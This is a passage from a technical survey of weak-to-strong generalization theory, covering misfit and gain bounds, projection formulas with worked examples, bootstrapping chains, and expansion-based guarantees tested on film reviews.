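But misfit was consistently larger than gain, although under the theorem it should exceed gain by at most the 1/√k term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best such student, gain and misfit matched much more closely. This supports their explanation, but it measures success against a model's predictions rather than the true labels, which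 a developer wants the student to get right.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to accuracy. A student can lower its cross-entropy by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu and colleagues drop both convexity and realizability. They treat the two trained models as random, because a different training sample would have produced a different supervisor and hence a different student. Many supervisors could have led to the same student, and the average of their predictions is what Xu and colleagues call the posterior mean teacher. Call it the averaged supervisor. For squared error, averaging over all this randomness gives

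student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2 × √(student error) × √(squared distance from student to averaged supervisor)

If the student matches the averaged supervisor, the last term disappears and the gain equals the misfit. The student improves for the same reason that the mean of several noisy measurements is, on average, closer to the truth than a single measurement. This holds wherever the truth lies, so the result does not need realizability.

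It also limits what the student can correct. Averaging removes errors that vary between supervisors but leaves those they all share, so a student that matches the averaged supervisor can do no better, on average, than the mean prediction of all possible supervisors. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the student can remove an error that every supervisor makes if the student's features cannot express that error.

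Xu and colleagues then ask when training would bring the student to the averaged supervisor, and give an example using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor's weights vary randomly with variance B. The student fits the weak labels using random combinations of the inputs as features, and there are fewer labels than input dimensions. As the number of features grows far beyond the number of dimensions, the student converges to the averaged supervisor, and its misfit falls towards

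B × (1 − labels / dimensions)

With 40 labels for every 100 dimensions, misfit and gain both settle at 0.6B. Xu and colleagues note that in this setting a larger student makes a gain easier to achieve but does not necessarily maximise it.

The example is extreme. The average weight vector stays bounded in length as the number of dimensions grows, so the supervisors' mean prediction shrinks to zero and almost all of a single supervisor's output is random variation. The student improves by learning only 40% of that variation. This shows that a gain is possible without a convenient assumption about the truth, but a fine-tuned language model's errors are unlikely to be mostly noise of this kind.

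To test the idea on language models, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several supervisors from the same pretrained model on separate data and combined their predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students with one supervisor, mainly because their results varied less. Larger students with a single supervisor also came closer to those with combined supervision, as the theory suggests. But larger students improved mostly because their bias was lower, and bias was the main part of the error in these runs. Averaging away random variation does not obviously explain this drop in bias.

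### Disagreement as a limit on the gain

In the Pythagorean bounds, disagreement guarantees a gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also derive a bound in which it limits how far the student can move from its supervisor in either direction. For classifiers scored by KL divergence,

|student error − supervisor error| ≤ constant × √disagreement

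This result does not require convexity, realizability, or a student that is the best fit to the weak labels, but every model must give every class a probability above zero. A student that closely imitates its supervisor can be neither much better nor much worse than the supervisor. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement that any gain requires, so Yao and colleagues warn against fitting those labels too closely.

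Their experiments with longer training had a worse result for GPT-2 than the one described earlier for Pythia. After more passes through the weak labels, the accuracy of the largest model, GPT-2-XL, fell below the 90.95% of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. The two-sided bound allows this because it doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor. They prove a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will be overconfident too.

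In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues extend the two-sided bound to forward and reverse versions of both KL divergence and cross-entropy. They also prove, independently of Mulgund and Pabbaraju, that reverse KL guarantees a gain at least as large as the disagreement when convexity and realizability hold. Their intuition is that forward KL makes the student match all of the supervisor's predictions, including its unreliable low probabilities, while reverse KL lets the student focus on the supervisor's confident answers.

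Reverse KL produced a better student than forward KL in all 12 of Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 comparisons. When they reversed 30% of the weak labels, a GPT-2-Medium student reached 90.0% accuracy with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With half the labels reversed, forward KL did better, at 54.0% against 45.4%, though they ran the noise tests only once. These results favour the training method that the Pythagorean bound covers, but they do not show that the bound's conditions hold. Yao and colleagues suggest that training only a final linear layer satisfies the convexity condition. The scores this layer can compute do form a convex set, but the theorem concerns probabilities, which usually do not, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out.

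Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, go further in favour of staying close. They study distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions and the student is usually the smaller of the two. Their bound concerns the generalization gap, which is a model's loss on new, correctly labelled data minus its loss on its own training labels:

student's generalization gap ≤ supervisor's generalization gap + σ√(2K)

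K measures how far the student's whole training process diverges from the supervisor's, and σ measures how much the supervisor's own gap varies. If the supervisor generalizes well, a student that stays close to it will too. Under the lower bound, a student whose supervisor generalizes badly can do much better than it only when K is large.

This result bounds a different quantity from the misfit theorem, although the two look like opposites. It bounds the student's generalization gap, which is its true error minus its misfit on the training examples, because the training labels come from the supervisor. A student with a high error and an equally high misfit would have no gap, so a bound on the gap cannot show whether the student beats its supervisor.

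### Why the two kinds of bound are compatible

The two-sided bound works like a triangle inequality. It uses the distances from the supervisor to the truth and to the student, but not the angle between those two directions. Under squared error, for example, a supervisor error of 5 and a misfit of 4 correspond to distances of √5 and 2. The student's error can then be anything from 0.06, if the student moved straight towards the truth, to 17.9, if it moved straight away.

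Convexity, realizability and exact minimisation supply the missing angle. They rule out most of that range and leave an error between 0.06 and 1. The Pythagorean bound is therefore stronger but covers fewer cases. The first of Yao and colleagues' two papers proves a bound of each kind, and the two are consistent.

The two also suggest different advice because they describe different changes in disagreement. In the Pythagorean bound, misfit is the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the weak labels as well as it can. It can be large because the supervisor makes mistakes that the student cannot express, but not because training stopped early. In the two-input example, a student that answers 8 and 8 when the truth is 3 and 3 has a misfit of 20 and an error of 25, five times the supervisor's. The bound does not apply to this student because the student has not minimised its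 misfit.

The warning against close fitting is about how far a single student moves towards its supervisor during training. In the same example, a student that answers 3 and 3 is exactly right and has a misfit of 5. If further training moves its answers to 4 and 4, its misfit falls to 4 but its error rises from 0 to 1. Its error is still lower than the supervisor's, as the Pythagorean bound guarantees.

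If the student is flexible enough to reproduce everything its supervisor does, the smallest possible misfit is zero. Exact training then makes the student a perfect copy of its supervisor, and both bounds give a gain of zero, however good the student's representation is.

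## What gap do the disagreement bounds favour?

For a given supervisor, the best student should have intermediate capacity, because a student that can represent very little learns neither the task nor the supervisor's mistakes, while one that can represent everything copies all of those mistakes. The misfit theorem doesn't show which student is best, because it assumes that every student being compared can represent the truth. Li and Cai drop this assumption and still get an exact formula for the student's error, but only for a simple kind of student.

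### What the student loses, inherits and filters out

The student in their formula fits a linear function of frozen features by squared error, with unlimited weak labels and no penalty on large weights. Training it amounts to a projection: the student keeps the part of the supervisor's function that its features can express and drops the rest. Li and Cai state the result (their Proposition 4.1) for any weighted mixture of supervisors. With a single supervisor it becomes

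student error = lost truth + inherited error

gain = filtered error − lost truth

Each term is a mean square. Lost truth is the part of the true function that the student's features cannot express. Training on correct labels would not recover it, so it equals the ceiling error. Inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the features can express, and filtered error is the rest.

The proof again uses Pythagoras' theorem. The student differs from the truth by the inherited error minus the lost truth. These two are at right angles, so the student's squared error is the sum of their squares. The supervisor's squared error is likewise the sum of the squared inherited and filtered errors, and subtracting the student's squared error from it gives the gain.

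Misfit mixes filtered error with lost truth, because the student drops both. For this kind of student, Li and Cai's results give

gain = misfit − 2 × overlap

where the overlap is the average of truth × (supervisor − student) over all inputs. If the features can express the truth, the overlap is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the linear case of the theorem by Charikar and colleagues. A positive overlap means that some of what the student dropped was correct.

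The formula also shows that the accuracy gap only loosely constrains the student's error. Let the ceiling error be A and the supervisor's error be E, with E larger. Li and Cai prove that the student's error can be anything from A to A + E, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can express. PGR can therefore be anything from 1 down to −A/(E − A). In one of their examples, the ceiling error is 2 and the supervisor's average error is 5, which splits into a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can express only the smaller part has an average error of 3, while one that can express only the larger part has an average error of 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

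### Four students of one supervisor

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a task has four directions, meaning four uncorrelated features of equal variance. Their true weights are (2, 1, 0.5, 0), and the supervisor's weights are (1.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7). The supervisor's squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.49, which total 1.05. Four students use the first one, two, three and four directions respectively.

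| Directions | Lost truth (ceiling error) | Inherited error | Student error | Gain | PGR | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 1.29 | −0.24 | – | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-direction student has the lowest error, the two-direction student has the highest PGR, and the largest student copies the supervisor. The smallest student has no meaningful PGR because its ceiling error is above the supervisor's error. Misfit is highest for the only student that does worse than its supervisor. Most of what that student drops is correct. The overlap is 0.85, so the student's gain is 1.46 − 2 × 0.85 = −0.24, which is a loss.

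Adding a direction recovers the truth in that direction but also adds the supervisor's error there. The larger student is better exactly when the squared truth in the added direction exceeds the supervisor's squared error. Directions 2 and 3 are worth adding because the squared truth is larger in both, at 1.00 against 0.36 in direction 2 and 0.25 against 0.16 in direction 3. Direction 4 is not worth adding, since the squared truth is 0 and the squared error is 0.49. Once a student can represent the whole truth, further directions can only add more of the supervisor's error.

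Among students that differ only in this way, the best one is therefore never larger than the smallest that satisfies realizability, and it may be smaller. For example, if the supervisor's weight in direction 3 were 1.1, its squared error there would be 0.36, and the student would do better without that direction even though the true function uses it. The best gap can then violate realizability, which the misfit theorem assumes.

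A larger pretrained model may represent the task more compactly, rather than simply having all the features of a smaller one plus some extra ones, so more parameters need not mean more directions. In this family of students, misfit falls to zero as the student grows, whereas Burns and colleagues found that larger students disagreed more with their supervisors. A fifth student whose only feature is the true function would lose none of the truth, inherit an error of only 0.12, and have a misfit and gain of 0.93. It would disagree with its supervisor more than the three-direction student does and be much more accurate, which looks more like the 2023 language results. Under the identity, a better representation always helps, but extra directions help only as long as the supervisor's labels are informative about them.

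### A weaker supervisor for the same student

Now keep the three-direction student and make the supervisor worse by 0.5 of squared error, placed in either direction 4 or direction 1.

| Supervisor | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Worse in direction 4 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Worse in direction 1 | 1.55 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

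The student cannot express direction 4, so extra supervisor error there does not increase the student's error, and the gain doubles only because the supervisor got worse. Extra supervisor error in direction 1 passes to the student in full. The student's error nearly doubles while its misfit and gain do not change, so a developer tracking either number would not detect the increase.

Charikar and colleagues suggest that their theorem might motivate a search for supervisors with a large misfit. This search could disappoint, because direction 4 has the largest misfit in the table and the student is no better for it. A less accurate supervisor can still be the better choice if its errors are in different directions. A supervisor with a squared error of 1.5, all of it in direction 4, would teach this student the task perfectly.

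These conclusions depend on exact projection. With a penalty on large weights, or early stopping, the formula gains another term, and the student may even need the supervisor to be wrong. In Li and Cai's example, the true answer is 1 and the student shrinks every label by half, so a supervisor that answers 2 produces a student that correctly answers 1, while a perfect supervisor produces one that answers 0.5. The student does worse than its perfect supervisor, even though realizability holds, because it has not minimised its misfit. The formula also covers only squared error and linear students, so it describes full fine-tuning only where a linear approximation does. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data.

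### The gap in the molecule experiments

Charikar and colleagues' molecule experiments also kept the student, MolBERT, fixed and varied the supervisors' hidden size, the number of values the network carries for each input position. The table shows their results for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats, averaged over three ways of splitting the data. The third column is the misfit theorem's bound on the student's error. The last column is the student's error minus that bound, which is how far the gain fell short of the misfit.

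| Supervisor's hidden size | Student error | Supervisor error − misfit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.071 | 0.897 | 0.174 |
| 64 | 1.144 | 1.062 | 0.082 |
| 48 | 1.129 | 0.973 | 0.156 |
| 32 | 1.130 | 1.062 | 0.068 |
| 24 | 1.120 | 1.033 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 1.195 | 1.146 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.187 | 1.150 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.240 | 1.196 | 0.044 |

The widest supervisor gave the best student and the narrowest gave the worst. In between, size 24 did slightly better than 32, 48 and 64, but those four students' errors differ by at most 0.024 and varied by a similar amount from split to split, so they are best treated as equal. Widening the gap by shrinking the supervisor did not help here, but the harm was modest, with a twelvefold cut in the supervisor's hidden size raising the student's error by about 16%.

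On ESOL, the solubility dataset, the student's error rose much more, from 1.39 with the widest supervisor to about 3.4 with the two narrowest. On FreeSolv, a third set of molecules, the narrowest supervisor again gave the worst result (10.4), but the best student came from size 64 (3.84), not size 96 (4.78). The theorem's bound favoured size 32, whose student had an error of 5.00. The results for size 96 varied so much between splits that this ranking of the top few may not be reliable.

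The shortfalls on Lipop are positive in every row and tend to be larger for the wider supervisors. By Li and Cai's formula, a shortfall is twice the overlap between the truth and what the student dropped. Perhaps the better supervisors had learned parts of the task that no linear function of MolBERT's features could express, so more of the student's disagreement with them was a mistake. Limited training data must also account for some of the shortfall.

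### Why misfit cannot set the gap

Misfit is an outcome of training, so a developer has to train every candidate pair to compare gaps by their misfit. The theorem doesn't determine how misfit will change as the student or the supervisor grows. In the four-direction example, misfit fell as the student grew, then rose again with the well-aligned fifth student.

Misfit can rank trained students by error only if they share a supervisor and can all represent the truth. The student with the highest misfit then has the lowest error. If some students cannot represent the truth, a high misfit may mean that a student failed to learn something the supervisor had right, and if the supervisors differ, misfit does not show how much error remains. Charikar and colleagues' selection rule picks the student with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit, but measuring supervisor error requires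 correct labels. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can, in general, determine even whether the gain is positive.

### One large step or several small ones

Bootstrapping through a chain of intermediate models helped Burns and colleagues' students on chess. The identity gives an exact condition for when such a chain helps, because it holds for any supervisor, including a model that was itself trained on weak labels. The final student loses the same truth whichever model labels its data. An intermediate model therefore helps exactly when

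‖P(intermediate − truth)‖² < ‖P(supervisor − truth)‖²

where P keeps the part that the final student can express and ‖·‖² is the mean square. The condition mentions neither the size of each step nor the intermediate model's overall accuracy.

In the four-direction example, the largest student can copy the three-direction student exactly. Learning from that model instead of the original supervisor reduces its error from 1.05 to 0.56. But the three-direction student does worse when it learns from the two-direction student, as its error rises from 0.56 to 0.65. When the final student has all of the intermediate model's directions and some extra ones, using the intermediate model helps if the supervisor's squared error across the extra directions exceeds the squared truth. This is the opposite of the condition for adding a direction to help, so a chain helps a student that was too large for its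 supervisor and harms one that was not.

Small steps have no advantage in this example. Each model in the chain copies the one before it, so going from two directions to three and then four ends at 0.65, the same as going directly from two to four. The smallest model determines the result, so a developer could stop there and deploy it. On chess, however, accuracy kept rising along the chain, which this example cannot reproduce.

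Training through an intermediate model can help when neither its features nor the final student's contain the other's. Suppose both models can represent the truth, and the supervisor has a squared error of 0.3 in each of two other directions. If the intermediate model can express only one of these directions and the student only the other, each inherits an error of 0.3 when it learns directly from the supervisor. If the student learns from the intermediate model instead, it ends with no error, because the intermediate model removes one of the supervisor's errors and the student removes the other.

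Training through an intermediate model can also do harm even when every model can represent the truth. Suppose the supervisor has a squared error of 1, all in a direction that the final student cannot express. If the student learned directly from the supervisor, it would inherit none of this error. Now suppose the intermediate model has a feature that mixes this direction in equal parts with one that the student can express. The intermediate model's squared error is 0.5, half the supervisor's, but part of it now lies in the direction that the student can express. The student copies that part and ends with a squared error of 0.25, so the intermediate model is a worse supervisor despite being more accurate.

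*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the supervisor's probabilities for each successive piece of text. The first supervisor, a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning, scored 39.8%. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 53.0%. A 3-billion-parameter student peaked at 60.4% when trained by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below the 61.4% it reached when trained directly by the smaller one.

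Longer chains did no better. With 7 billion parameters, the student peaked at 72.7% when it learned directly from the smallest model and at 70.0% to 71.3% when it learned through intermediates. With 14 billion, it peaked at 77.7% directly and 76.8% through intermediates. A modified version of the method gave the same ordering at all three sizes. The differences are small, but they all favour direct transfer. The projection formula does not cover this kind of training, so it is only an analogy for the result. Direct transfer was also already working well, as it was for Qwen3 on chess.

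Uzunoğlu and colleagues' best chess chain selected the more reliable labels at every step. The Qwen3-14B model at the end of the chain beat a copy that learned in a single step from Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the weaker models. The chain's advantage over plain chains grew with each step. Selection gives each step some information about which labels are wrong, and in the projection model a plain chain of growing models lacks that information.

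### Theories of longer chains

The idea of an intermediate model is older than weak-to-strong training and began with transfers in the other direction. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) placed a medium-sized network between a large teacher and a small student that would otherwise have had trouble imitating it. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) gives a bound for chains of this kind. At each step,

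student error − supervisor error ≤ O(C / n^ρ) + ε

where C measures the student's complexity, n is the number of examples, ρ sets how fast learning improves with more of them, and ε is how badly the student's function class approximates its supervisor. Adding up the steps gives a bound for the whole chain. Every extra step adds a learning cost, so a chain has the better bound only if the separate values of ε add up to much less than the ε of one large step. That can happen when a small model has to approximate a large one. In weak-to-strong training the student usually has no trouble approximating its supervisor, and the bound has no term through which it could become better than the supervisor. It limits the damage from each step and cannot explain a gain.

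*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) derives a best number of steps for a different problem, in which a trusted weak AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. The paper models each step as a contest whose odds depend on the two systems' skill ratings. The best number of steps is the one that maximises the product of the overseers' chances of winning. For instance, if one large step succeeds 70% of the time and two smaller steps each succeed 90% of the time, two steps are better because both succeed 81% of the time. Small steps help because the overseer's odds improve as the gap narrows. No comparable rule holds for training on weak labels, where the error the strong model inherits depends on the direction of the supervisor's mistakes as well as their size.

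Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) give a fuller account of repeated training in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*. They study a chain of linear models that all have the same number of features. The first model fits noisy labels. Each later one fits its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs, with fewer examples than features, so it can recover only the part of its predecessor that lies in the directions those examples span. Each step therefore projects the previous model onto a new random subspace.

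Noise is spread over all directions, and each projection removes some of it. The true signal also shrinks, but more slowly if the inputs vary strongly along it. In the simplest case, where the truth lies along a single direction, the squared error from lost signal after t steps is

r² × s × (1 − (s / (s + τ))^(t+1))²

Here r² is the squared size of the true weights, s is the variance of the inputs along the true direction relative to any other direction, and τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. This term grows with every step. When s is large, the error from noise shrinks by a factor of about 1 + τ per step.

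For example, with twice as many features as examples, s = 25, and r² and the noise variance both equal to 1, Wu and colleagues' formulas give a total error of 1.07 for the first model. The error falls to 0.69 after one further step and to its lowest value, 0.62, after two, then rises to 0.71 after three and 0.91 after four. If the chain continued indefinitely, it would erase the signal and the error would approach 25.

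Their chain therefore has a best length even though its models are all the same size. It improves because each model has too little data to copy its predecessor fully. With at least as many examples as features, every model would copy the first exactly. The 2023 chess chain used new puzzles at each step, which may have helped in a similar way. EleutherAI's relabelling rounds reused the same data, so they do not test this.

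## When can a student correct labels by treating similar inputs alike?

The projection formula describes a student that copies every error its features can express, and it doesn't account for similarity between inputs. Suppose a supervisor labels a film review positive whenever it contains "incredible". It mislabels a review that calls the film "an incredible burden", but correctly labels one that says "a horrible burden". A student that treats these two reviews as the same must get both right or both wrong. If the supervisor labels most reviews of this kind correctly, the student fits the labels better by getting both right.

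*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this intuition into error bounds for classification. The supervisor may abstain, and its coverage is the share of inputs that it labels. The paper studies how the student corrects some of the wrong labels and how it answers correctly on inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. The supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so repeated labelling would not average out its mistakes.

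### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The bounds rest on three definitions.

- Neighbourhood: the inputs that count as similar to a given input, such as its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose representations lie within some distance of it. The relation is mutual.
- Robustness: a student is robust at an input if it gives every neighbour the same label as the input itself.
- Expansion: take any set that makes up more than a share q of the correctly labelled inputs. Its neighbours must include more than c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. With c = 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled inputs.

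Expansion only has to hold for sets that the student could produce, such as the inputs on which some permitted student is both correct and robust. Whether expansion holds also depends on the size of the neighbourhoods. A wrongly labelled input may have no correctly labelled neighbour if the neighbourhoods are very small. Very large neighbourhoods include inputs with a different true answer, so even a perfect student isn't robust.

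### Correcting wrong labels

Take one true class, such as negative reviews, and consider only the inputs that the supervisor labels. Let a be the share it mislabels and R the share of those wrong labels that the student corrects. Misfit is now the share of labels that the student disagrees with. In a yes/no task, every disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake, so

student error = misfit + a − 2aR

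Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and a student corrects 12 of them but makes 5 new mistakes. The student disagrees with the labels on 17 inputs, so its misfit is 17%. Its error is 13%, which is the misfit plus the label error minus twice the share of labels it corrected (17 + 20 − 24).

A developer who knows nothing about R can conclude only that the student's error is at most misfit + a. Expansion supplies a minimum for R. A student that fits the weak labels reasonably well is right on most of the correctly labelled inputs. Some of their neighbours have wrong labels, and a robust student gives those neighbours the same answer. Since all these inputs belong to one true class, that answer is right for the neighbours too. Therefore

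R ≥ c × (share of correctly labelled inputs at which the student is right and robust)

After some simplification, this leads to Theorem 4.1:

student error ≤ misfit + a × (1 − 3c/2) + [2a / (1 − 2a)] × r

where r is the share of labelled inputs at which the student isn't robust. The theorem requires a to be below 1/2 and q to be below ¾(1 − 2a). It also requires that the student disagree with its label, or fail to be robust, on at most a share (1 − a + 3ca)/4 of the inputs. If r is zero, comparing the theorem with the identity above shows that it guarantees the correction of at least 3c/4 of the wrong labels. A tighter version in the appendix amounts, for a fully robust student, to

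R ≥ c × (1 − a − misfit) / (1 − a − ca)

An earlier bound for self-training by Wei and colleagues (2020), which Lang and colleagues restate for comparison, starts from the student's mistakes instead. If the student copies the wrong label of one review, it must also get that review's correctly labelled neighbours wrong. Copying a share s of the wrong labels reduces the misfit by a·s, but the mistakes on neighbours add at least c(1 − a)s, where c now measures expansion from wrongly to correctly labelled inputs. Copying is therefore guaranteed to increase the misfit only if c exceeds a/(1 − a). Theorem 4.1 has no such threshold and holds for any c above zero, although a small c may not give a useful bound.

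### Answering where the supervisor abstained

For unlabelled inputs, the argument uses both directions at once. Let m be the share of unlabelled inputs in the class that a robust student gets wrong. Its mistakes force mistakes on correctly labelled neighbours, and its right answers force disagreements with wrongly labelled neighbours. If both kinds of expansion equal c, then

misfit ≥ c × m × (1 − a) + c × (1 − m) × a

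and solving for m gives

m ≤ (misfit − ca) / (c × (1 − 2a))

Theorem 4.2 extends this inequality to imperfect conditions. It replaces the fraction with q if q is larger, and adds (1 + a/(1 − 2a)) × r′, where r′ is the share of unlabelled inputs at which the student isn't robust. It also requires misfit + r′ to be less than c(1 − q − a).

With full robustness (c = 1 and q = 0), the bound becomes (misfit − a)/(1 − 2a), so a student whose misfit is exactly a makes no mistakes. Blum and Mitchell proved this bound in 1998 for co-training, where the supervisor and student see different parts of each input, and the two parts are statistically independent within each true class. Within a class, the supervisor's mistakes therefore don't depend on what the student sees.

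Coverage doesn't appear in the formula, but the bound by Wei and colleagues, when adapted to this setting, requires the supervisor to label at least two thirds of the inputs.

### From every neighbour to most neighbours

To give every neighbour of an input the same label as the input, the student must be adversarially robust, because a single contrived paraphrase that changes its answer violates the condition. Lang and colleagues require only robustness on average. Let γ be the average probability that the student labels an input and a random neighbour differently. Then at most a fraction γ/η of inputs can have more than a fraction η of their neighbours labelled differently from them. Both theorems still hold if r counts only these inputs.

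In exchange, expansion must hold even after removing a fraction η of the links between a set and its neighbours, with links weighted by how common the linked inputs are. A larger η reduces r but makes this condition harder for the data to satisfy.

The relaxed condition can still loosen the bound in Theorem 4.1 considerably. A student that changes its answer on 2% of random neighbours satisfies the condition with η = 10% and r of at most 20%. This raises the bound by up to 0.06 when the supervisor's error is 0.11, and by up to 0.39 when it is 0.33.

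### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Their supervisor was a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. It labeled only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier on the frozen features of SentenceBERT, a network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

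To estimate expansion, they generated neighbours by paraphrasing. A paraphrase model first rewrote a labelled review without either word, and GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include the opposite of the word in the original. They trained five classifiers on different subsets of the data and used the lowest expansion they found. The misfits and student errors below are the worst of the five runs.

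| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Misfit | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion, correctly to wrongly labelled | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Bound, labelled reviews | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student error, labelled reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Expansion, unlabelled to correctly labelled | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion, unlabelled to wrongly labelled | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound, unlabelled reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
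| Student error, unlabelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The tighter version of the bound correctly predicts that the student will correct the supervisor's errors on negative reviews, and it predicts no correction on positive reviews. The student's error was well below the supervisor's on negative reviews and slightly above it on positive reviews. Averaged over the five runs, the student was actually about 2 points more accurate than the supervisor on positive reviews, but results varied by more than that between runs. On unlabelled reviews, the student did much better than guessing in both classes.

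These are not complete guarantees, because the calculation ignores the robustness term. On labelled negative reviews, the bound would stay below the supervisor's error as long as the student was non-robust on at most about a quarter of them. The bound for unlabelled negative reviews is more fragile because it divides one small difference by another. Using the rounded figures in the table, a misfit of 0.13 instead of 0.12 would raise it from about 0.35 to 0.64.

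The expansion estimates could be too high, because the five classifiers may miss the set that expands least, or too low, because generating one neighbour per review misses other neighbours. Lang and colleagues also used a classifier trained on correct labels to check that paraphrases kept the true sentiment, so a developer without correct labels could not repeat the measurement in this form.

How well a student corrects weak labels depends heavily on its representation. A second student used bag-of-words features, which only record which words occur in a review. With correct labels, it reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the SentenceBERT student. With the weak labels, it reached 50.1%, while the SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%. The bag-of-words student had learned the supervisor's rule exactly and classified every unlabelled review as negative.

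### What the theorems imply for the gap

The table uses Lang and colleagues' formulas to show how the requirements change as the supervisor gets worse. They don't vary the capability gap themselves.

| Supervisor error a | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty factor for non-robust inputs, 2a/(1 − 2a) | 0.28 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Upper limit on q, ¾(1 − 2a) | 0.585 | 0.255 | 0.075 |
| Expansion that makes copying a bad bargain, a/(1 − a) | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
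| Expansion needed to certify a perfect student, Theorem 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| The same, tighter version | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

When the supervisor's error is 0.45, the student has almost no room for inconsistency. If the student isn't robust at 5% of inputs, the penalty alone is 0.45, which equals the supervisor's error, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement. With a supervisor error of 0.11, the penalty for the same 5% is only 0.014.

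The row for Theorem 4.1 concerns a student that corrects every wrong label. Its misfit is exactly a, so for a robust student the bound is a(2 − 3c/2), which is below a only if the expansion c exceeds 2/3. At a = 0.45, the theorem's condition on misfit raises the required c to 0.93. A worse student, which corrects only half the wrong labels but makes no new mistakes, needs an expansion of just over 1/3. The theorem guarantees only a certain number of corrections, so any disagreement beyond that number counts as a possible mistake. More misfit therefore weakens this guarantee but strengthens the one by Charikar and colleagues.

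A weaker supervisor may also label a smaller share of the inputs. Coverage does not appear in the formulas, but lower coverage can by itself reduce expansion, because more inputs are unlabelled and each of them is less likely to have labelled neighbours.

But expansion also depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. The word-counting rule is a favourable case, because changing one word can turn a wrong label into a right one. A language model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand its paraphrases too, and then the wrongly labelled inputs have few correctly labelled neighbours. So an erratic supervisor could be better than a consistent one with the same error rate. The theory does not imply that a weaker supervisor always leads to less correction.

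The student's size and ceiling accuracy don't appear in the bounds. A student can reduce its misfit by copying more wrong labels, but then it has to treat neighbours differently. To improve the guarantee, a stronger student must be more consistent across neighbours. Greater flexibility alone can weaken the guarantee, because a more flexible class of students can produce more sets of right and wrong answers, and the lowest expansion among those sets can only stay the same or fall. If larger pretrained models are more consistent across paraphrases, which is a separate empirical question, the theory would explain why the larger students in the 2023 language experiments copied fewer mistakes.

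### Very weak supervisors and overlapping patterns

Expansion is abstract, and it is hard to tell in advance which datasets will satisfy it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes a concrete source of expansion. In its setup, inputs can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both.

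The supervisor reliably labels overlapping inputs, which contain both patterns, by using the easy one. From these labels, the student can learn how the hard pattern relates to the answer and apply that to inputs with only the hard pattern, where the supervisor does little better than guessing. How well the student learns the hard pattern depends on the number of overlapping inputs, so a large dataset with few of them helps little.

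Their theorem uses the framework of Lang and colleagues and has the same form as the identity above. Let e be the supervisor's error on inputs with only the hard pattern. On those inputs,

student error ≤ misfit + e − 2ce × (1 − d − r)

Here c measures expansion between these inputs and the overlapping ones, d is the student's disagreement with the correct labels on overlapping inputs, and r is the share of overlapping inputs at which the student isn't robust. Suppose the supervisor guesses, so e = 0.5, and the student has learned the hard pattern perfectly. Then the student disagrees with half of the supervisor's labels on hard-only inputs, and the bound is 1 − c. The theorem guarantees an improvement over guessing if c is above 1/2.

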